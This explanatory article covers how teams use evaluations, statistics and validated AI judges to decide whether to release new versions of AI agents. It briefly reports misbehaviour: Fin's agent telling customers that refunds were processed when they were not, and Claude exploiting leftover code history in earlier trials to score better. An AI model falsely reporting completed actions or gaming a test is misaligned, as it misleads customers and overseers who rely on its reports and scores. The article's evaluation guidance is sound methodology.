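# How people turn evaluation results into release decisions for AI agents

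## How ordinary software is released, and what changes with an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools to look up information, such as a customer's order, and to change things outside the conversation, such as by issuing a refund or editing a file. Companies change their agents often, and someone has to decide whether to release, fix or drop each new version. The evidence for that decision comes from evaluations (tests that give the agent sample tasks and score the results), from live users, and from people who have tried the agent themselves. Much of the method comes from ordinary software engineering, but some of it doesn't work for agents.

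Fin, which makes a customer-service agent of the same name, faced such a decision in 2024. The agent had been answering from a summary of each customer's problem, and the team wanted to give it the whole chat history instead. This looked like an obvious improvement because models had become more powerful. But an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's work) detected a significant rise in hallucinations, which are answers that the source material does not support. With the full history, the agent had started to write like a human support representative. For instance, it told customers that it had already processed their refunds, which it could not do at the time. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months on prompt changes, replays of old conversations and reviews before shipping a version that resolved more conversations than the original and hallucinated less.

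### The vocabulary, on one refund

Suppose an AI support agent has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works through this example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also defines most of the terms used below.

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it (prompts, tools, memory, settings) that lets it read the refund policy, check who the customer is and send money. An evaluation measures the model and the harness together. A new version of an agent may be a new model, a new tool, or a single changed sentence in the prompt.

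A *task* is one test case with a success criterion. Here, the test case is a customer with a refund request, and the criterion is a list of things that must be true at the end. One attempt at a task is a *trial*, and evaluators run several because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Each trial produces a *transcript*, the full record of messages and tool calls, and an *outcome*, the state of the world afterwards. The transcript may not match the outcome, as when the agent assures the customer that the money is on its way but the payments database contains no refund.

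A *grader* is the code, model or person that scores a trial. Anthropic's example uses several graders on the same refund. Code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund exists, that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid out no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. An AI judge reads the transcript to assess whether the agent showed empathy, gave a clear explanation and based its statements on the policy it looked up. The team can require every check to pass or set a threshold for a weighted total. A *false pass* is a failed trial that the grader marks as a success. For example, a grader that read only the agent's closing message would approve the trial with the missing refund.

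### The conventional route to release

When programmers change ordinary software, such as the code that calculates refund amounts on a shop's website, they also write unit tests, each of which covers a narrow piece such as a single function. A colleague reads the change in a step called code review. The change then enters continuous integration, the practice of merging everyone's work frequently and testing it automatically each time.

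In *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum describes how Google divides up its testing. Only fast, reliable tests run before a change joins the shared code, because keeping engineers waiting is expensive. Slower tests run afterwards. The aim is to find faults early, since the cost of a bug grows almost exponentially the later someone catches it. An automated process then assembles a release candidate, a deployable package of code and configuration, and runs larger tests on it in a series of test environments. The largest are end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system with several of its real dependencies. People often do some manual testing at this stage too. A *release gate* is the rule for releasing a version, holding it for review or rejecting it, based on its scores. For conventional software, the rule can simply require every test to pass.

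Some faults appear only under real traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* therefore recommends a gradual rollout, in which a small share of traffic goes to the new version (the "canary") and the rest stays on the old one while engineers compare the two. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate rises by just 1 percentage point. This limits the harm to users but makes the fault hard to see on a graph of the whole service, so the engineers plot each version separately. If the new version's error rate differs too much from the old one's, they pause the rollout and return users to the previous version (a "rollback"). They continue monitoring after the rollout is complete.

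Releases get this much attention because they often cause failures. Google attributes the majority of its incidents to pushes of new software or configuration, and *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

### Error budgets

Developers get credit for shipping quickly, while site reliability engineers, who keep the service running, get credit for stability and so have a reason to resist every release. *Embracing Risk* describes how Google resolves this conflict with an *error budget*. Product managers set a reliability target for the service, and a monitoring system measures its actual reliability. The error budget is how much more the service can fail without missing the target. Releases can go out while some of the budget remains.

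With a target of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1%. The service may therefore be completely down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, as Google's *Availability Table* shows. Teams that count requests instead of minutes are allowed 1,000 failures per million. Under Thurgood's sample policy, if a service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team stops all changes except top-priority fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles disagreements.

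A gradual rollout slows the rate at which a faulty release uses up the budget. If a release fails 20% of requests, it uses up the whole month's budget in 3.6 hours when everyone gets it at once, but in 72 hours when it receives 5% of traffic, assuming steady traffic and no other failures.

Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on using AI to run its services, that error budgets remain the industry standard. The same arithmetic works for agents, but failures are harder to count. Monitoring for an ordinary web service can rely on error codes and response times, but a message that falsely promises a refund arrives on time with a success code. Someone has to grade live conversations before failures of that kind can be counted against an error budget.

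Failures also differ in severity. Google makes this point about conventional software, contrasting profile pictures that fail to load with a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, for which taking the entire service down would be appropriate. A refund agent can make both minor and severe errors, and a single pooled failure rate would hide the difference.

### What an agent breaks

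Conventional testing depends on repeatability. Tannenbaum recommends "hermetic" tests, which run in a self-contained environment so that the same code should give the same result each time. A failure then points to something that changed. Engineers call a test flaky when it passes on some runs and fails on others, and they treat flakiness as a problem to remove. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, liken agent tests to flaky ones because a trial can pass today and fail tomorrow with nothing changed in between. But an agent's variation is part of the product. When the test environment causes flakiness, engineers commonly retry the test until it passes. Retrying the refund task until it passes would hide a failure that some customers will encounter.

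There is also no single right answer to compare against. Huo and colleagues note that a query can have many acceptable replies, and that which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing for systems built on language models, follows earlier researchers in concluding that evaluators of these systems should look at performance across a group of related cases, whereas in traditional software a single failed test indicates a regression. A release gate for an agent therefore has to use success rates, along with an estimate of how much those rates can vary by chance.

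Small changes are also less safe with an AI agent. Google's release engineers favour them because they are easy to undo, but a prompt edit can have a large effect even though it is easy to undo. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. The team's evaluations showed no regression during several weeks of internal testing, and the change shipped on April 16, 2026. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic says it will now run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to that prompt.

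Conventional software teams avoid running every test for every change by working out which tests a change could affect. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta and point out that a change to an agent does not show which test questions it will affect. One full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours, and their data cover 574 runs in 52 days, or about eleven a day. Meta's workflow now offers fixed subsets of questions that span the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the estimate of the full score was off by 1.4 percentage points on average. That is useful for tracking progress, but an average error of that size matters a good deal when the score is one point from the release threshold. She and Lin did not measure how often using a subset would lead to a different release decision.

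The unit of evaluation changes too. Fin evaluates the whole conversation, because a new version may differ in what the agent says, when it asks a clarifying question or when it calls a tool. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. An agent that misreads the order number in its second message can go on to issue a polite, correctly formatted refund for the wrong purchase, and checking each step in isolation might not reveal the error. Conventional testers can measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, for example as the share of its statements that ran. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, so teams decide by judgement when they have tested enough.

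Even an ordinary bug can look different inside an agent. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any Claude Code session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To users, the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

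The model itself can also change. Google's principles of release engineering begin with reproducible builds, which means that the same inputs give the same product each time. A team that rents its model from another company can't guarantee this, because it does not control all of its inputs. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a scenario, with illustrative numbers, in which an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday, the provider silently updates the model, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. No test fails, and the team finds out from customers. Fin also warns that the system a team evaluated will not be the one it is running three months later.

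This problem is older than agents. Tannenbaum already includes services owned by other teams and periodically updated machine-learning models among the dependencies that engineers should test continuously. The same remedy applies to agents: the team keeps a *regression suite*, a set of tasks the agent already handles, and reruns it to catch anything a change has broken. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists four occasions for rerunning it: a new model or provider, a new prompt template, a change in how the system ranks retrieved documents, and a major update to the documents themselves. Rollback is less effective for agents because it can restore the team's own prompts and code but not a model that the provider has altered.

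### The people and what they supply

Evaluation engineers build and maintain the infrastructure that runs trials, stores transcripts and computes scores. Anthropic tried several arrangements and had the most success when a dedicated team owned this infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks and ran the evaluations.

Domain experts know what a correct refund looks like. Anthropic considers a task good when two of them would independently reach the same verdict on a trial. Huo and colleagues want these experts to keep sampling transcripts after release. Product managers decide what the agent is for and how much failure users will tolerate, much as they set the target behind an error budget. Anthropic suggests that they also write tasks, along with sales and customer-success staff, who are close to users.

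Hands-on testers use the agent and report their impressions, a practice often called a "vibe check". Claude Code's developers relied at first on feedback from employees and outside users, and added formal evaluations later. Hands-on testers can notice faults that no written task covers. Their reports are most useful when they test the same version customers use. After the faults of spring 2026, Anthropic committed to having more of its staff use the exact public build.

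The *release owner* answers for the decision to ship. In conventional software, the owner can rely largely on a rule, such as shipping if the tests pass and there is budget left. Fin has two fixed rules for its agent. It never knowingly ships a version that resolves a smaller share of conversations, or one that hallucinates more. Beyond those rules, the decision is a judgement based on the AI judges' scores, what people found when they read the conversations, and how much money and time the new version takes. Fin has held back versions that clearly improved the resolution rate, because the conversations showed problems such as worse handoffs to human staff.

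## From repeated runs to a score, and what chance can do to it

The score a release owner sees, such as 92.4%, is usually calculated by averaging the trials of each task, then averaging across tasks. A grader marks each trial as a success or a failure, or gives partial credit. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. If every task counts equally, the score depends on how many tasks of each kind the team put in the suite. An agent that is weak on refunds will score better when the suite has few refund tasks, and running more trials won't correct for that.

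The same agent also scores differently from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, for 60,000 trials in all. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even for the half of the configurations that used a temperature of zero, a setting that should make the model always pick its most likely next word. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed by a phrase. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

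### Capability suites and regression suites

A *capability suite* contains tasks that the agent often fails. Anthropic advises starting with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. A *regression suite* should have a pass rate near 100%, so that a drop signals a fault. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs a separate suite for each purpose. Once an agent passes most of a capability suite, the tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite, which the team runs continuously.

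Treating a task as solved after too few trials creates false alarms later. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will pass three trials in a row about half the time. If the team then counts the task as solved, the agent will soon fail it and seem to have gotten worse, even though nothing has changed. Running more trials first makes this less likely.

A capability suite is saturated when the agent passes every task in it that can be solved. Scores become hard to interpret well before that point. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, but looks the same as going from 40% to 45%. Progress also slows because only the hardest tasks are left, along with any broken ones that no agent could pass. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review startup that was initially unimpressed by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested coding only in a single attempt, so it missed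 the model's gains on longer tasks and built a new suite. A flat score on a saturated suite is therefore weak evidence that a new version is no better.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A programmer can ask a coding agent for several fixes and keep one that works. A customer who wants a refund expects to ask once. Evaluators use two measures for these situations. If each trial of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

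- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, is p^k

With p at 75% and three trials, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k when researchers working on code generation were already using pass@k. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

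Raising the 61% to the eighth power would have given 2%, which is too low because the formula applies to one task at a time and tasks differ in difficulty. For example, two tasks with success rates of 100% and 50% have pass^3 values of 100% and 12.5%, which average 56%. Cubing their average success rate of 75% would give 42%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore tell evaluators to compute the measure for each task first and average afterwards. One agent in the data of Bjarnason and colleagues had an average success rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Raising the average to the fifth power would have given 0.5%.

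This matters for release because agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose one agent always succeeds on three quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds 75% of the time on every task. Their pass^3 scores are 75% and 42%. If the first agent's failures are all of a recognisable kind, the team can send those requests to human staff, but it can't do this for the second agent, which may fail on any task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task as "outcome consistency", adjusted for accuracy so that agents don't score higher just for being more capable.

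The true p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from n trials with c successes. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six successes in ten trials give a pass^3 estimate of 20/120, or 17%. Cubing the observed 60% success rate gives 22%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. The formulas also need at least k trials per task, so estimating pass^8 requires at least eight runs of every task.

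Looking at both measures can change what a team concludes about a new version. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training, on 507 tasks from five areas of business. The average success rate rose in every area, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support, but there was no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do some of the time, so a release note promising new abilities would have been wrong.

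### Reading a small gain

Suppose a team runs each of 500 tasks once on its current support agent and once on a candidate. The current agent passes 456 tasks (91.2%) and the candidate passes 462 (92.4%). The candidate passes 30 tasks that the current agent fails, and fails 24 that the current agent passes.

To see how much of this could be chance, we can score each task +1 if it is newly passed, −1 if it is newly failed and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.012, which is the gain of 1.2 points. The variance of the scores is about 54/500, or 0.108. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from −1.7 to +4.1 points, so the candidate could plausibly be more than a point worse than the current version.

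Only the 54 tasks whose result changed help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be a coin toss, and a fair coin tossed 54 times splits at least as unevenly as 30 to 24 about half the time. McNemar's test is based on this idea, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, recommends it for matched trials. When each task has several trials, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the test to whether each task succeeds in every trial. It also uses another paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to detect partial improvements, such as going from one success in three trials to two.

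Comparing the versions task by task is called pairing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged model developers to adopt it, along with other statistical practices already standard in experimental science. Pairing helps because similar versions tend to fail the same tasks, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. In the invented example, it reduces the standard error only from 1.7 points to 1.5, because with one trial per task, a lot of the remaining noise comes from chance within the trials.

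Wang (2025) measured these effects separately in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the conventional 5% significance level if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. For readers who have only the headline scores, Wang notes that the standard error of the difference is often close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). This gives 1.3 points for the example, which is accurate enough to show that a gain of 1.2 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

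An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the two versions are equal. *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for cases where the trials don't provide enough evidence for either. The team can then collect more data or decide on other grounds.

### How many tasks and how many trials

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks an evaluation needs. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that number is about 7.85 × V / d², where d is the difference to detect, as a fraction, and V is the variance of the task-by-task differences. In the example, V is 0.108, so a team needs about 85 tasks to detect a difference of 10 points, 340 for 5 points, 2,100 for 2 points and 8,500 for 1 point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, the team could reliably detect a change of about 4 points.

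These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's advice that 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in an agent's development. Early changes often have large effects, which small samples can detect. Detecting improvements in a mature agent that gains a point at a time takes far more tasks.

Miller's example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but it assumes no randomness in the answers, and agents' answers have plenty. With the amount of randomness from another of his examples, the same formula gives about 3,900 tasks with one trial each, or 1,260 tasks with ten trials each. The second plan uses more than three times as many trials, so it makes sense only if new tasks are expensive to write.

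Running an agent more times on the same tasks estimates its success rate on those tasks more precisely, but doesn't show how it would do on others. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Treating the 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

Wang, however, finds that repeats are very useful. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Differences in difficulty between tasks add a lot of uncertainty to a single version's score, but they largely cancel in a paired comparison of similar versions. The remaining uncertainty is mostly luck within the trials, which repeats reduce. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation covers only luck within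 the trials, so it shows whether an agent is better on those particular tasks. That is the right question for a regression suite of must-pass tasks, but a team that wants to predict results on new customer requests also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

*AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop within a single scenario takes about 100 trials. At $5 to $15 a trial, checking 50 scenarios once would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of trials by 78% in its experiments. *Physical AI* cites a smaller saving of up to 32% for tests of robots. The stopping rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data, because stopping whenever the score looks good makes a lucky result more likely to pass.

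Scores close to 100% need a different method. If an agent passes 20 trials out of 20, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, puts the lower limit for the true success rate at 83.2%, as *Physical AI* notes. So 20 correct refunds out of 20 are still compatible with an agent that gets one refund in six wrong.

### Trials that fail together

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, and often they aren't. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail for the same reason. Leftover files can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the code history from earlier trials. Anthropic's remedy is to start every trial in a clean environment.

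Repeated trials can reveal whether a hidden condition is affecting several runs at once. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when trials share such a condition, pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, is at least as high as the average success rate to the power k. Suppose a team runs one refund task in batches of three, and the agent succeeds only when the test payment service is up. If the service is down for a quarter of the batches, the average success rate is 75%, and the chance of three successes in a batch is also 75%, compared with 42% if the trials were independent. A gap that large is a reason to inspect the test environment. The check works best within a single task, because differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same kind of gap across a whole suite.

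Tasks can be related too. A team might write ten variations on each of 50 customer conversations and count them as 500 tasks. Miller advises calculating the standard error from the groups of related tasks. When he did this for a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large as when he treated each question as independent.

Published error bars may be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the invented example, the real standard error would be roughly 2.5 to 3.7 points. The example's calculation leaves out some sources of error, such as mistakes by an AI judge.

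### Flaky tests and unreliable agents

Ordinary software teams have a similar problem with flaky tests. In 2016 Google reported that almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness, and that about 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. New flakiness appeared about as fast as engineers removed it.

Nearly every agent task can behave this way. If an agent had a 95% success rate on each of 500 tasks, two runs of the same version would give different results on about 48 of them, and about 24 of those would pass in the first run and fail in the second. Newly failed tasks are therefore worth investigating, but many of the failures will turn out to be chance.

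*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a "flakiness budget" for each test, under which a pass rate of 85 to 95% is acceptable and a test that passes 40 to 60% of the time should be redesigned. The paper suggests one run for a test of a single tool, and 20 to 50 for detecting a regression. But 18 passes in 20 runs give a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 97%, so 20 runs are too few to show with confidence that a test is in the acceptable range. The advice to redesign also suits regression suites better than capability suites, because a well-built task that the agent passes half the time may simply be hard, and it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

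### What an evaluation report has to state

A report should identify the exact model, prompts, tools, settings and grader version used. It should give the number of tasks, trials per task and groups of related tasks, and include every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, that choice alone could raise the score by several points.

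For comparisons, Miller recommends reporting the paired difference with its standard error and 95% interval. Milletarì and Kundu want reports to include the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k, with enough detail on individual tasks to reveal regressions. The table breaks down the invented example by task type.

| Type of task | Tasks | Current version | Candidate | Newly passed | Newly failed | Difference in points (95% interval) |
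|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 250 | 94.4% | 96.0% | 10 | 6 | +1.6 (−1.5 to +4.7) |
| Refunds | 100 | 88.0% | 82.0% | 5 | 11 | −6.0 (−13.8 to +1.8) |
| Other requests | 150 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 15 | 7 | +5.3 (−0.7 to +11.4) |
| All | 500 | 91.2% | 92.4% | 30 | 24 | +1.2 (−1.7 to +4.1) |

The overall gain now looks less reassuring, because the candidate did worse on refunds, where mistakes cost money. The drop could be chance, and the more categories a report has, the more likely one of them is to look bad by luck. The sensible next step is to run the 100 refund tasks several more times on both versions before deciding.

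*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds recurring failures to the report, along with the frequency and severity of errors and the completeness of each run's record. It keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

Known faults in the test itself belong in the report too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined a public collection of failed agent runs. In one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They recommend reporting the agent's own errors separately from runs that the harness ended.

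## AI judges and the people who check them

The calculations so far treat every pass and fail as correct, but graders make mistakes too, and running more trials doesn't average those mistakes away. If a grader passes half of all failed refunds, it will have the same error rate whether the test has 50 tasks or 5,000.

### Code, AI and human graders

Code is usually the best grader for anything it can check. It is fast and cheap, it gives the same verdict every time, and an engineer who doubts a verdict can read the code. It can also check the outcome directly, for example by searching the payments database for the refund. But code is rigid. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer. A code grader can also require something the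 task never mentioned, such as saving a script in a particular folder. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader. If many trials all fail, the task is probably broken.

Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. At Fin, reading conversations by hand stops being practical somewhere in the hundreds, while AI judges can grade a replay of a few thousand in under an hour. AI judges can also assess things that are hard to express in code, such as whether an explanation was clear. However, their verdicts vary between runs, and a team can't tell from a judge's prompt how often the judge is wrong.

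Software testers use a "test oracle" to decide whether a result is correct, and they have long struggled with cases where none exists. Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that a benchmark comes with the correct final state for each task, but a company serving live customers usually has no such record. The company uses an AI judge instead, often assuming that the judge would give the same answer as a check against the correct final state.

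### How a team validates a judge

The team first writes a rubric, the standard the judge has to apply. Vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. "Did the agent announce a refund that it never issued?" is a better question than "Was the agent helpful?" because it has a definite answer.

A domain expert then labels a sample of transcripts as pass or fail. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* recommends about 100 transcripts for each type of failure, half passes and half fails, even if failures are rare in practice. If 5% of conversations fail, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five failures, too few to show how often the judge misses one.

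Next, the team runs the judge on the same transcripts and calculates two rates. The *true-pass rate* is the share of successes that the judge passes, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of failures that it passes. A judge can have high overall accuracy even when its false-pass rate is very high. In an example from Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, 90% of the test data are passes, so a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate even though it catches no failures.

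Someone then reads the transcripts on which the judge and the expert disagree, revises the rubric or adds labelled examples to the judge's prompt, and runs the judge again. skills.sh sets aside 10–20% of the transcripts as possible examples and uses 40–45% to revise the judge until it passes over 90% of successes and catches over 90% of failures. The team keeps the rest for a single final test, because a judge will look better on the transcripts used to tune it than on new ones.

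That final test contains only about 22 failures. If the judge catches 20 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from roughly 72% to 97%, so it may still be missing more than a quarter of failures.

The human labels need checking as well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI judges of code summaries and the notes programmers attach to their changes. When human raters disagreed with each other, comparing the judges with the raters' pooled label often made the judges seem as good as people or better. A team can guard against this by having two experts label the same transcripts independently, then looking separately at the ones where they agree.

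A validated judge can change if its provider updates the model behind it. A drop in scores might then mean that the agent got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled examples into the outputs the judge normally scores. Because the examples are fixed, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The examples serve as a regression suite for the judge. Ordinary test code rarely needs one because it changes only when someone edits it.

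### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that experts often don't know what they want before they start grading, although the procedure above assumes they do. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, drafts checks as code or judge prompts, and selects the drafts that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that extracted entity names from tweets.

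The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift". Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades.

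Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The researchers compared this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see more students' work. The study was small, with nine people and one task, but Im found a similar problem with customer-service conversations. Two annotators reading the same policy document agreed only 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with it. After they met, narrowed the question to whether the final state complied, and relabelled everything, agreement rose to 74%. Allowing for chance, agreement was still weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

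Experts should therefore grade some transcripts before anyone finalises the rubric. One of the nine participants suggested grading at least 20. When the rubric changes, the team should review the earlier labels, or it will be measuring the judge against two different standards. The team may also have to repeat the process for a new version of the agent. For example, an agent that gains the ability to issue refunds can fail in ways that nobody considered when it only answered questions.

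### Correcting the pass rate

Once a team knows both rates, it can correct the judge's score. The judge passes some real successes and some failures, so

observed rate = true pass rate × true-pass rate of the judge + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

and solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and adds confidence intervals.

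Suppose a judge passes 98% of successful refund conversations and 50% of failed ones. If it reports a pass rate of 90%, the true rate is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or about 83%. The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. If the agent's true pass rate rises from 80% to 85%, the reported rate rises from 88.4% to 90.8%, so a gain of 5 points appears as 2.4. Because the gain shrinks by about half, detecting it takes roughly four times as many tasks if the variance stays the same.

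The corrected pass rate is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If the team measured the 50% on 50 failed conversations, its 95% interval is about 37% to 63%. Even if the other numbers were exact, the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 77% to 87%. The uncertainty grows as the two rates get closer together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a judge passes everything, that difference is zero, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

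The judge may also make different mistakes on two versions of an agent, which can distort a comparison between them. Suppose a new version of the refund agent still has a true pass rate of 80%, but its failures sound more convincing, so the judge passes 60% of them instead of 50%. The observed pass rate rises from 88.4% to 90.4%. If the team corrects the new result with the old false-pass rate, it gets 84% and wrongly concludes that the agent improved by 4 points.

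*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go with real data. An AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. This was an extreme case, since the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the test didn't involve agents.

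Fiedler had better results with PPI++. It starts from a version's human-labelled pass rate, then adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on the full test differ from its scores on the labelled sample. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology case it identified the right winner but estimated the gap at about 14 points. Both PPI++ and separate error rates require fresh labels for every version, which means extra work every week for a team that changes its agent weekly. Fiedler advises teams to report both error rates with intervals and to make weaker claims when the rates are high.

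### Satisfied customers whose tasks had failed

Teams often check a judge against human labels of satisfaction with a conversation, but a judge that predicts those labels well can still be poor at telling whether the agent did the job.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested this at Amazon. They ran 25 agent configurations, built on models from six providers, through retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench with simulated customers, which produced about 3,700 transcripts. The benchmark determined which tasks had succeeded, mostly by checking the final database. Three people who did not know the outcomes also rated a sample of 150 transcripts that included many failures.

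The panel rated 40 of the 150 conversations as satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%). The failure rate across the whole sample was 57.3%, so a satisfying rating was essentially no indication of success. With only 40 conversations, the 57.5% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, but ratings and success were also uncorrelated across all 150. The researchers cut one agent off after six steps, and it never completed a task. The panel still gave it an average of 4.6 out of 7, higher than the average for seven of the eight working versions.

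Among conversations that an AI judge of customer satisfaction approved, the agent had failed the task in 62% of the airline ones and 24% of the retail ones. The airline policy may explain part of this difference, because many of the airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and a customer who gets a forbidden refund has reason to be pleased.

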